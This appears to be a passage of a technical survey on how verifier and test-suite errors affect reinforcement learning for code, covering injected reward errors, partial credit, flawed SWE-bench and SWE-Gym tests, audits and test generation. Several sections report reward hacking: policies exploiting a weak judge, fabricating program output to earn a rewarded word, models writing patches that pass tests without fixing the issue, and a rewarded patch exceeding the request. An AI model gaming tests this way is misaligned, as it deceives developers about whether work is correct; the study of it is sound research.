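Verifier errors that affect a whole group of programs appear to do less harm than errors on individual programs, although most of these comparisons have only one or two runs. If all 16 programs in a group are correct, their advantages are zero, and they stay at zero if the verifier wrongly fails every program. But if it wrongly fails only one, that program gets an advantage of −3.87, so training penalizes a correct program in a group that would otherwise have given no signal.

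When a group does contain different rewards, reversing them all reverses every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times its normal value. At p = 0.1, training keeps 80% of the signal on average, and at p = 0.5 it keeps none. (Clipping makes this relationship inexact during later updates on the same programs.)

Plesner and colleagues then tried higher rates of whole-group reversal on Qwen3 8B. They averaged two fixed evaluations late in training, so they couldn't choose the best checkpoint for each run.

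| Groups reversed | Average score | Difference from no errors, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | – | – |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The average loss at 20% is small, but the interval includes losses of almost three points. These intervals cover only the variation between training runs, so results on a different set of problems could vary more. At 50%, the average score fell to 0.355, and scores differed greatly between runs.

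The result at 20% also shows how a model can do better than its verifier. Although the rewards were reversed in a fifth of the groups, the models at their best checkpoints passed all three tests on about 83% of single attempts, compared with 81% without errors. Both figures come from only two runs. Because the errors were random, the model had no consistent mistake to learn.

Some of the improvement may have come from formatting. A missing code block always lowered the reward by 0.25, even when the other rewards were reversed, so the models received a reliable signal to include one. Plesner and colleagues also varied the rates of false positives and false negatives separately, but their method gives almost the same advantages when the two rates are swapped, so it cannot show which kind of error does more harm.

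They also replaced the test run with language models that read the code and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy finished at 0.869, close to normal training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Each result comes from one run, but the results are consistent with the policy learning to exploit the weaker judge's errors, which it could not do if those errors were random.

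### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random verifier errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is correct. The chance of a systematic error also depends on the task or on what the model wrote, so the model can learn to trigger or avoid it.

The study used arithmetic instead of code because adding precise errors required a verifier that was otherwise always right. The tasks were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The study trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. The table gives pass@1 on 500 new questions.

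| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
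| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although some models still had lower scores when training ended. Systematic false negatives also delayed learning, but the models could recover by learning to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

Systematic false positives had more lasting effects. When the verifier accepted answers within 10% of the right one, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all rewards were then 1, so there was little left to learn from and accuracy plateaued, whereas with "python" it collapsed.

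The difference between the two words came from what the models wrote with them. After "Certainly", they usually went on to solve the problem normally. With "python", they wrote something that looked like a program and then made up its output, so rewarding "python" encouraged a method that gave wrong results.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that answers containing a phrase would get from a perfect verifier. A positive value means that these answers are correct more often than the others. They tested 51 three-word phrases, with one training run for each. Four examples from OLMo3-7B show the pattern:

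| Phrase that earns a reward | Conditional advantage | Frequency before training | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases associated with correct answers usually led to a plateau. Those associated with wrong answers caused collapse if they were common at the start, but usually faded if they were rare. A likely reason is that accepted methods compete, as described earlier, and a rare method loses to a more common one that earns the same reward.

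The initial error rate does not capture these differences. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues took a verifier that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one, and changed it to accept wrong answers on only one side. The new verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training with it gave worse results, probably because the models learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

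The effect also depends on the policy and on how consistently the verifier makes the error. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it. The base models stopped exploiting the error when "python" earned a reward only half the time, since a correct answer always earned one.

When a perfect verifier was used on one training step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were mostly only delayed. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step. The models often kept the rewarded phrase but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

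### Why the studies reach different conclusions

J can also be misleading, as the experiment with "python" shows. The verifier accepted every correct answer, so J could never fall below zero, yet the models collapsed. Rad and colleagues' theory assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to earn a reward. In this experiment, one kind of wrong answer always earned a reward and became more common until it displaced the correct ones.

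Gupta and Joshi use the distinction between random and systematic errors to reconcile much of the research in their survey. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and repeat the error. Errors the policy can exploit cause plateaus or collapse. Task-specific errors that the policy doesn't exploit tend to have a limited effect or reduce accuracy gradually. They put the naturally flawed tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* in the second group.

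Two mathematics studies in the survey tested different kinds of reward error and got different results. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for a random 40% of questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a test, compared with 75.9% without errors. Zhu and Kang replaced the correct answers with the model's own wrong answers, so training consistently rewarded mistakes that the model already tended to make. They found steady losses, which reached 9.8 points when all the answers were replaced.

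Some losses under random errors have other explanations. El Mansouri and colleagues found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, but they trained for a fixed time, left out clipping and penalized movement away from a reference model. With that penalty, the theory no longer predicts that a noisy run eventually catches up. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points.

Not every result fits the theory. In the study by Lv and colleagues, a Llama model collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although J was 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. The evidence is also narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

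A gap in a test suite is a systematic error, and the arithmetic results suggest that its effect depends on what else the wrongly accepted program gets right. If a program scans correctly except that it starts the best sum at 0, rewarding it would more likely cause a plateau on that task. Frequently rewarding a program that always prints NO could cause collapse, because that program solves nothing. Egashira and colleagues did not train on code, so applying their results here is an extrapolation.

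### Why partial credit did not reliably help

Rewarding programs for the share of tests they pass can break ties within a group, but it assumes that a program that passes more tests is closer to a correct solution.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared the pass-rate reward with one that requires a program to pass every test. They trained for 768 steps with 16 programs per problem, using GRPO and RLOO, which, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives results on 403 contest and LeetCode problems. Pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts passes every test.

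| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, all tests required | Pass@1, partial credit | Pass@16, all tests required | Pass@16, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

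Partial credit sped up early learning for the DeepSeek model under GRPO, but the advantage disappeared. Pass@16 was lower with partial credit in all four comparisons. Giving harder tests more weight did not help, nor did using partial credit for only the first third of training. For 97% of the training problems, the choice between the two rewards made no difference to whether the DeepSeek model could solve them after GRPO training.

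The partial scores made the rewards more varied. Among groups with any difference in reward, 77.5% had at least three different scores. But the higher scores often went to the wrong programs.

One task was to compute a grid in which each cell holds the product of all the other cells, modulo 12345. A program that divided very large integers passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program passed fewer tests because of a logical error, but its approach was closer to a correct solution. Suppose four programs pass 84%, 40%, 40% and 20% of the tests, and the two at 40% need only small repairs. Their advantages are +1.62, −0.26, −0.26 and −1.11, so training reinforces the program with the wrong approach and discourages the two that are nearly correct. If the reward required every test to pass, all four would score zero and the group would have no effect on the update.

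Li and colleagues looked for this pattern in 392 tasks where no program in the group passed every test. They asked DeepSeek-R1 to compare each failed program with a correct solution and judge whether it needed only a small repair or used an unhelpful approach. In 57.4% of the tasks, at least one program with an unhelpful approach had a positive advantage while at least one nearly correct program had a negative one.

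They also measured how one update changed the probability of a known correct solution. Some programs in a group raised it and others lowered it, so the combined change was usually close to zero. When they added a correct program to the group, the update raised the probability much more clearly, under either reward.

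## What happened when models were trained on real, flawed test suites

Real test suites contain errors that nobody chose, unlike the errors researchers inject into a verifier. One way to measure the effect of a real suite's errors is to train the same model twice on the same tasks, once with a weak suite and once with a stronger one.

### Three tests per task or a hundred

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (July 2026) describes such an experiment. It used MBPP, which has about three tests per task, and the extra tests that EvalPlus supplies for those tasks, which average about 105 per task. One set of models was rewarded for passing the original tests, and the other for passing the extra tests. All the models started from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder and were trained with GRPO on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, with eight programs per group. The study repeated each kind of training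 with five random seeds.

Both sets of models then attempted 292 tasks they had not trained on, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval. The study scored all their answers with the extra tests. It preregistered this comparison, fixing the main analysis and the rule for interpreting it before training began. The original tests would count as harmless on average only if the analysis could rule out a loss of 1.5 percentage points or more.

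The models trained on the extra tests finished 0.20 points ahead, and the 95% upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points. Six ways of calculating the bound gave values between 0.70 and 1.07, all within the margin.

The bound is less reassuring because these models improved so little. Either kind of training added 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval, or about 2 points overall. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of that gain.

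The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than the others, because their tests were easier to pass. This lead did not carry over to the held-out tasks, so a developer who compared the two sets by training reward would have preferred the wrong one.

### Where the reward went to wrong programs

Sampling a few programs per task before training was enough to predict which tasks would reward wrong programs. The study drew 16 programs per task from the model before training and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra ones. Across tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests during training, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Controlling for task difficulty hardly changed the correlation.

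The check found a gap in the tests for 77 of the 250 training tasks. On these, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. About half of the rewarded programs that failed came from 18 tasks, so the check shows where repairs would matter most, although it requires a stronger test suite for comparison.

A correct program can fail the extra tests, because those tests have faults too. One task asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters. The reference solution overwrites its best result instead of keeping the larger one, so for the text `Aaa` the tests expect 0 when the right answer is 1. Of that task's 102 extra tests, 48 expect wrong answers. Another task specifies whole-number inputs, but three of its tests supply decimals, which make correct programs crash. Some rewarded programs were correct but too slow for the extra tests' large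 inputs.

The study therefore examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones. Under its written rules, a program didn't count as wrong if it failed because of a bad test or a time limit. That left 47.57% classed as genuinely wrong, with an interval of 36% to 61%. An earlier version of the rules had given 68.84%. The same experiment with two other models gave 45.37% for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and 62.78% for Llama 3.2 1B, though the Llama programs were checked less thoroughly.

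The comparison was therefore between two imperfect test suites. The extra tests rejected some correct programs, which may have held back the models trained with those tests and hidden some of the harm done by the original ones. A more accurate suite could have produced a larger gap.

### Did the models learn the errors?

The evidence suggests that the models mostly kept making mistakes they already made, rather than learning to write more of the wrong programs that earned rewards.

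The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that chance could explain. The study also sampled new programs from the three models as they were before training, on 11 tasks that had produced many such errors. Among programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, the typical wrong output was at least as common before training as after it on nine of the 11 tasks, or on seven under a different way of combining the models. The policy also did not settle on one wrong answer. On the task that produced the most of these programs, the 55 that the study judged wrong were all different.

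Training did sometimes push the model towards wrong programs. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so only wrong programs received positive advantages.

Four hundred steps may be too few for errors that the tests miss to become more common, so a second preregistered experiment trained DeepSeek-Coder and Llama for 800 steps, with three seeds for each test suite. The share of groups whose accepted programs all failed the extra tests did not grow. This is fairly strong evidence against an increase for DeepSeek-Coder, but the Llama runs varied so much that the analysis would have missed a rise of four percentage points about 63% of the time.

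Any harm from training on flawed tests might also be concentrated on tasks whose tests have similar flaws. On the 47 held-out MBPP tasks with a gap in their original tests, the Qwen models trained on the original tests scored 1.60 points lower than the other Qwen models. With DeepSeek-Coder, training on the original tests led to scores 1.39 points higher, so the Qwen result may be chance.

All these models have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and all the tasks are short. The 800-step runs also reused the same 250 tasks. The experiment does not establish what would happen to a larger model trained for longer on more varied tasks.

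### How a merged fix becomes a test suite

Much current training uses tasks from real software projects, where a correct solution is harder to define. On the code-hosting site GitHub, someone reports a problem in an *issue*, and a developer proposes a change in a *pull request*, often with new tests. If the project's maintainers approve the change, they merge it into the code.

Researchers turn this history into a training task by restoring the project to its state before the change. The agent receives the issue and the old code, but not the tests, and must produce a *patch*, a set of edits to the code. Researchers then run two groups of tests on the patched code. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests cover behaviour that already works and should keep working. The reward is 1 only if every test passes.

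Task collections usually accept a task if the developer's fix passes the tests and the old code fails them. This shows that at least one patch can earn the reward, but not that other correct patches would earn it or that wrong ones would fail.

The tests often depend on details of the original fix, because their author already had that fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two examples from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks that software engineers had already screened for unfair tests. In one, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the developer added but the issue doesn't mention, so a correct patch that uses another name fails immediately. In the other, the issue describes one fault in a mathematical function, but the pull request fixed three,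 and the tests check all of them.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. The tests required a particular implementation in 35.5% of the audited tasks and checked for behaviour that the issue did not request in 18.8%, while the remaining 5.1% had other problems. The rate across all 500 tasks is probably lower, since faulty tests are one reason a strong model fails.

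OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes, which human reviewers identified as the most common issue in 9.4% of the benchmark.

### Auditing SWE-Gym by running alternative fixes

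Benchmarks receive more scrutiny than training sets. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (November 2026), by researchers from AMD and several universities, examines SWE-Gym, a training set of 2,438 tasks taken from pull requests, and then measures how its errors affect training.

The researchers looked for false negatives one assertion (a single check within a test) at a time. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol compared each assertion in the fail-to-pass tests with the issue. If either model flagged an assertion as possibly rejecting a correct patch, both models' coding agents wrote alternative patches that followed the issue but differed from the developer's fix in the flagged detail. The researchers counted an error only if such a patch failed the tests when run. The models had no access to data on how often the task had been solved.

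Running the patch proves that the tests reject it, but language models still judge whether it is a reasonable answer to the issue. Two researchers checked 45 suspect assertions without knowing the audit's verdicts. They agreed that 33 of the assertions required something that neither the issue nor the existing code determined.

The researchers repaired tasks when they could, by adding the missing requirement to the description, and removed the others they had found to be flawed. The result, SWE-Gym-Verified, has 1,087 tasks, 184 of them with a repaired description.

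### Unsolved tasks often have faulty tests

The researchers also ran Qwen3.5-9B, the model they planned to train, eight times on each task. They then sampled 512 original tasks, excluding those the model always solved. In 74% of the tasks it never solved, a test rejected correct patches and the researchers could not make it fair by clarifying the issue. The same was true of 20% of the tasks it solved one to seven times. Counting only the errors that both language models confirmed, the figures are 68% and 13%. Human labels from an earlier project, covering the larger pool from which the sample came, give similar figures of 61% and 21%.

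Repairing the task descriptions provided a more direct check. After the researchers added the missing requirement, the model solved a task in 2.1 more of its eight attempts on average. The average did not change on tasks they reran without repairs. In one task, the program had to raise an error when a user removed a permission that did not exist, but the test also required an exact error message that the description omitted. Adding that message to the description raised the number of successes from zero to seven out of eight.

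A developer who assumes that unsolved tasks are the hardest would therefore be wrong about most of the unsolved tasks in this sample. Making more attempts at them would mostly waste computation.

### A quarter of accepted patches break something

To study false positives, the researchers collected 1,854 distinct patches written by Qwen3.5-9B that passed all the tests. They counted a patch as wrong only if both language models judged it incorrect and a script confirmed that it had changed something that should have stayed the same. The script had to give the same output on the old code and the developer's fix but a different output on the patch. For example, one accepted patch to the data library pandas ignored an option called `into`.

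By this rule, 26.1% of the accepted patches were wrong and 37.3% were undetermined. The two models agreed that the remaining 37% were correct. The rule misses patches that fix only part of the problem. It may also sometimes be too harsh, since of 15 patches it marked wrong, one human checker judged only 10 to be incorrect and the other only 12.

At every level of difficulty, 19 to 36% of accepted patches were wrong. The rate was about the same for easy and hard tasks, so a developer can't avoid wrong patches by choosing tasks of a certain difficulty. More than half of the tasks with an accepted patch had at least one that was wrong.

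### Which faulty tasks change the model

The faulty tasks that the model never solved are nearly harmless, because the rewards within each of their groups are almost always equal, and such groups drop out of the update. In three training runs on the original tasks, these tasks made up 11.1% of the groups but only 0.9% of those with mixed rewards. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved made up 16.6% of the groups and 19.5% of those with mixed rewards.

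In one of these tasks, the model must add a warning to pandas that a way of passing data will soon stop working. The issue does not give the wording, but a test requires the exact sentence from the developer's fix. All eight patches in one group added a warning. Two used the official sentence and passed, while four others failed only because they worded it differently. Subtracting the group's mean reward gives +0.75 to the two that passed and −0.25 to the rest, so the update favours the official wording over equally good alternatives.

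The model had probably seen the sentence in published pandas code. OpenAI found evidence of a similar effect in SWE-bench Verified, where models that had seen a task's solution during training were more likely to pass tests that required unstated details. Such tests can therefore reward a model for remembering a project's history as well as for repairing code.

In another task, the issue is a request to split one function's long results into pages, but a test requires the same change in a second function. Of 40 attempts, 30 failed only the test of the second function. In the only rewarded attempt, the model had changed the second function without being asked. Training on that attempt encourages the model to do more than the user requested.

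### Four training sets

To see whether the errors matter, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. Each run had 80 steps, with 16 tasks per step and eight attempts per task.

- The *original* set is the sample described above, with 77 never-solved tasks.
- The *filtered* set replaces those 77 tasks with others that the model sometimes solved, as a developer might do without looking at the tests.
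- The *audited* set comes from SWE-Gym-Verified and matches the original set in difficulty.
- The *hardened* set is the audited set with new tests against wrong patches.

The table gives the share of attempts that solved held-out tasks, using 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 638 from a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro.

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain over the untrained model |
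|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% | +1.4 points |
| Filtered | 61.3% | 51.4% | +0.9 points |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% | +3.9 points |
| Hardened | 62.6% | 57.3% | +4.5 points |

Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than models trained on the original tasks. Scores from individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but every audited run had a larger average gain across both benchmarks than every original run. The lead remained at least 1.4 points on each benchmark after removing any single run.

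The comparison may understate the value of an audit, because the original set was already better than raw SWE-Gym. The researchers had removed duplicates, unusable tasks and vague issues, and limited never-solved tasks to 15% of the set, down from 54% in the source pool.

Filtering by success rate gave no clear benefit, even though the filtered set had a higher share of groups with mixed rewards than any other set (70.8%, compared with 65.9% for the audited set). The filter had removed faulty tasks that hardly affected training and kept faulty tasks that did affect it. But the filtered set's average gain depends heavily on one poor run. Without that run, the gain would be 2.3 points, more than the original set's but less than the audited set's.

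The experiment cannot show which part of the audit helped. The audited set has fewer tests that reject correct patches, and the model has a real chance of learning to solve the set's never-solved tasks. Only 42 tasks have a repaired description, so most of the benefit must come from removing and replacing faulty tasks.

### Adding tests against wrong patches

For the hardened set, the researchers turned the scripts that had exposed wrong patches into 493 new tests, covering 143 of the 512 tasks. In a sample of patches accepted during training, the new tests caught about a quarter of the wrong ones.

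On the 143 tasks, the average reward during training fell by about 13 points. Stricter tests would lower the reward even if the model wrote the same patches, so the researchers applied the new tests to patches from models that had never trained on them. The reward fell by about as much. In the two pairs of runs the researchers could compare, training with the new tests raised the model's pass rate on them by only 0.4 and 1.8 points.

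The held-out scores changed by −0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and +1.1 on SWE-bench Pro, well within the variation between runs. With three runs per set, a modest benefit or harm could easily go unnoticed. The new tests also failed to catch three-quarters of the wrong patches, so the experiment tested only a mild change.

### Filtering by quality instead of success rate

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team reports a similar benefit from removing faulty tasks. The team built an agent that explores each project, runs commands and reads the tests, then judges whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests check what the instructions ask. Measured against human labels, the agent judged the tests less accurately than the instructions.

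As in SWE-Gym, tasks that a model never solved were more often low-quality. Training an internal Qwen model on the agent-approved tasks improved its results on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. Results on SWE-bench Verified stayed about the same.

This filter checks for reasons a task might be unfair, which a success rate does not show. But it also removes many never-solved tasks, so part of the improvement may come from wasting fewer attempts on them. The SWE-Gym experiment controls for this better because its original and audited sets have equal numbers of never-solved tasks.

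### A stronger search finds more accepted errors

The number of wrong patches found to pass a test suite depends on who looks for them. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write patches that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without fixing the issues. The models could see the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the developer's fix. A patch counted if it passed the tests but behaved differently from the developer's fix on at least one input.

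Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8% on average over three runs. Without the lines from the fix, Sonnet 5.5 found one for 32.0%. The tests were identical each time.

These figures describe what the tests permit. A policy may not get that far in training, because it normally sees neither the tests nor the fix. Some of the differences may also be harmless. The rates with the fix visible fall to 8.2% and 21.8% when only differences on inputs that the issue describes are counted.

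*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites a range of 25 to 28.5% from the first version of Rajan's audit, which Rajan has since revised. On three of the 14 SWE-bench Verified tasks counted in that version, the patches judged wrong were actually the developer's own fix. Correcting this lowered the rate from 28.6% to 22.4%.

Rajan also checked patches that developers had already used for training. The SWE-smith collection supplied successful attempts for fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter coding agent. Of 873 accepted SWE-smith patches whose text differed from the reference fix, 19.4% gave a different result from that fix on a case the issue describes. A language model judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes, compared with 5.4% for the R2E-Gym collection. One R2E-Gym patch set a cookie for every subdomain of a website even when the user had chosen the option meant to prevent that.

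These rates are much lower than SWE-Gym's 26.1%, but Rajan looked for patches that mishandle what the issue describes, while SWE-Gym's figure covers patches that break other behaviour. The two kinds of fault could add up in the same training set.

Reinforcement learning also searches for programs that pass the tests. A stronger policy could find incorrect programs that pass but that a weaker one never writes, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did. A policy may also learn to manipulate the grading process, which is a separate problem from tests that miss unintentional errors.

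### Strengthening loose tests in Arctic-SWE

The largest reported benefit from better tests on real projects comes from *Arctic-SWE*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026). They started with 17,861 tasks from three public collections. Every task had passed the usual check that the developer's fix passes the tests and the old code fails them. An agent with access to the tests then looked for mismatches and wrote wrong patches to confirm them. On 5,351 tasks (30%), a plausible wrong patch written from the issue alone earned the full reward.

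Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests for most of these tasks. The new tests had to reject the known wrong patches and accept the developer's fix, and every added check had to follow from the issue or from the project's established behaviour. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B twice on 4,889 tasks, once with the loose tests and once with the strengthened ones.

The model trained with the strengthened tests solved 59.1% of held-out SWE-bench Verified tasks after 200 steps, while the one trained with the loose tests never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. The model trained with the strengthened tests scored higher at every step where Liu and colleagues compared the two.

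Some of this lead may be due to chance, because each result comes from a single run. In the SWE-Gym experiment, three runs on the same original tasks differed by up to 4.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, more than the 3.6-point lead here. Leading at several steps is weaker evidence than leading in several separate runs would be, because a run that starts well often stays ahead.

Loose tests can also end practice on a task before the model has learned it, because the system permanently retires a task when all eight attempts pass. By step 250, it had retired 40.9% of the tasks with loose tests but only 29.0% with strengthened ones. A model trained with loose tests therefore misses chances to learn, even if it never picks up a bad habit from a wrong patch.

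A model can still improve a lot when trained with flawed tests. Using a carefully tuned training system, Liu and colleagues raised the same model from 47.4% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified with 3,606 R2E-Gym tasks that kept their original issues and tests. Training on tasks that had passed a fuller audit raised the score to 65.0%. Most of the improvement therefore did not require better tests, although the two runs also differed in other ways.

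### Why the cost of false positives varies so much

The next table shows three of these comparisons alongside the arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, in which the verifier accepted any answer within 10% of the correct one. The last column gives the advantage of the stricter check.

| Comparison | Model size | Steps | Tasks affected | Advantage of the stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
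| Arithmetic, approximate or exact answers | 1.7 billion | 500 | All | 16.4 points |
| MBPP, original or extra tests | 1.5 billion | 400 | 77 of 250 | 0.2 points |
| SWE-Gym, audited or hardened set | 9 billion | 80 | 143 of 512 | −0.1 and +1.1 points |
| Liu and colleagues, loose or strengthened tests | 4 billion | 200 | All 4,889 | At least 3.6 points |

The arithmetic and MBPP models are about equally large and trained for a similar number of steps, so size and training length cannot explain the difference between them. A more likely explanation is that the arithmetic model could learn a single habit, giving an approximate answer, that earned a reward on every question. The gaps in MBPP's tests have little in common, so a mistake that earns a reward on one task, such as miscounting capital letters, does not help with the next.

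The results of training also depend on the share of tasks with loose tests. On about two-thirds of the MBPP training tasks, almost no programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, so correct methods still had an advantage on those tasks. In contrast, all the tasks that Liu and colleagues selected had loose tests.

Real test suites may have gaps that a model could exploit more widely. The wrong SWE-Gym patches broke behaviour that the tests did not check, and a model could in principle learn to pay less attention to the surrounding code. There was no sign of this in 80 steps. The new tests rejected about 19% of the accepted patches on the hardened tasks throughout training. A more capable model might learn this habit sooner, or longer training might strengthen it.

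Short experiments can also miss harm that appears late. On a separate set of 100 tasks used to monitor the SWE-Gym runs, models scored similarly for the first 40 steps whichever training set they used. Models trained on the original tasks then declined from a peak of 52.5% to 48.0%, while those trained on audited tasks finished at 53.0%. Most of that decline does not appear in the held-out results because the researchers selected each run's best checkpoint for the final comparison. The audit had mainly removed false negatives, so this result is not evidence about false positives in particular.

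The SWE-Gym results don't compare false negatives and false positives on equal terms. The audit removed or repaired every task with a confirmed false negative, while the new tests caught only a quarter of the wrong patches. This difference may be part of why false negatives seem more harmful. Better tests have also improved training on contest problems, where a precise problem statement makes it easier to tell a wrong program from a correct but unusual one.

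The evaluation may miss an improvement. SWE-bench's own tests accept some wrong patches, so a model that stopped writing those patches could get the same score. Even on the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, Rajan found accepted wrong patches for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. The MBPP experiment is stronger in this respect because it scored held-out programs with the extra tests. None of these evaluations included sanitizer checks for memory errors or attacks on the programs, so a model's code could have become more or less secure without any change in its score.

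## Building tests that reject more wrong programs

Contest problems are well suited to building tests automatically because each problem statement sets exact limits on the input, and large collections of past submissions provide programs known to be right or wrong.

### From a problem statement to a test suite

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Write a generator, a program that produces test inputs.
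2. Write a validator, a program that checks each input against the limits in the problem statement, and discard the inputs that fail.
3. Run several correct solutions on the remaining inputs. Where they agree, their output becomes the expected output.
4. If the problem allows many answers, write a checker that accepts any valid output.
5. Run the suite on known-correct and known-wrong programs, and repair or drop tests that reject correct ones.

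For the stretch-sum task, the generator and validator can be very short:

```python
import random

def generate(n, low, high, seed):
    rng = random.Random(seed)
    return [rng.randint(low, high) for _ in range(n)]

def valid(numbers):
    return 1 <= len(numbers) <= 100_000
```

Calling `generate(10, -9, -1, 1)` produces ten negative numbers, which expose the scan that starts its best sum at 0. A call with n = 100,000 produces a list long enough to make a slow program time out. The fixed seed gives every rollout the same list. The validator rejects an empty list because the task doesn't define an answer for it.

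A checker is necessary for the earlier example of listing tasks so that each comes after the tasks it depends on. Here `before` holds pairs of tasks in their required order:

```python
def check(tasks, before, output):
    place = {t: i for i, t in enumerate(output)}
    return (sorted(output) == sorted(tasks) and
            all(place[a] < place[b] for a, b in before))
```

This check accepts every valid order and rejects lists that omit or repeat a task. Some checkers also need a reference solution. For example, if a program may print any smallest set of coins, the checker must compare the size of that set with the minimum found by the reference solution.

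The last step measures two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of correct programs that the suite accepts, and the true-negative rate is the share of wrong programs that it rejects. Youden's index is their sum minus 1. Suppose a developer has 40 correct and 60 wrong programs:

| Suite | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | Youden's index |
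|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 40 | 42 | 100% | 70% | 0.70 |
| Ten tests added | 30 | 57 | 75% | 95% | 0.70 |
| Two faulty tests removed | 39 | 56 | 97.5% | 93.3% | 0.91 |

The added tests reject 15 more wrong programs but also ten correct ones, so Youden's index doesn't change. The index improves only after the developer removes the two faulty tests. The final rates may be too favourable, because the developer used the same programs to choose the tests and to measure them.

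### CodeContests+

Wang and colleagues at ByteDance and Peking University automated most of this procedure to build CodeContests+, the new version of CodeContests. One language-model agent reads the problem, lists likely mistakes and special cases, and writes a generator. It also writes about 20 commands that run the generator with different sizes and kinds of input. A second agent writes the validator. The validator reports any limit that an input breaks, and the first agent then revises its generator.

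The validator may also be wrong. The system requires it to accept the sample inputs in the problem statement, which catches a validator that is too strict but not one that omits a constraint. For the task-ordering problem, a validator might fail to reject circular dependencies, for which no valid order exists. Some tests in CodeContests+ may therefore be invalid even though they all pass their validators.

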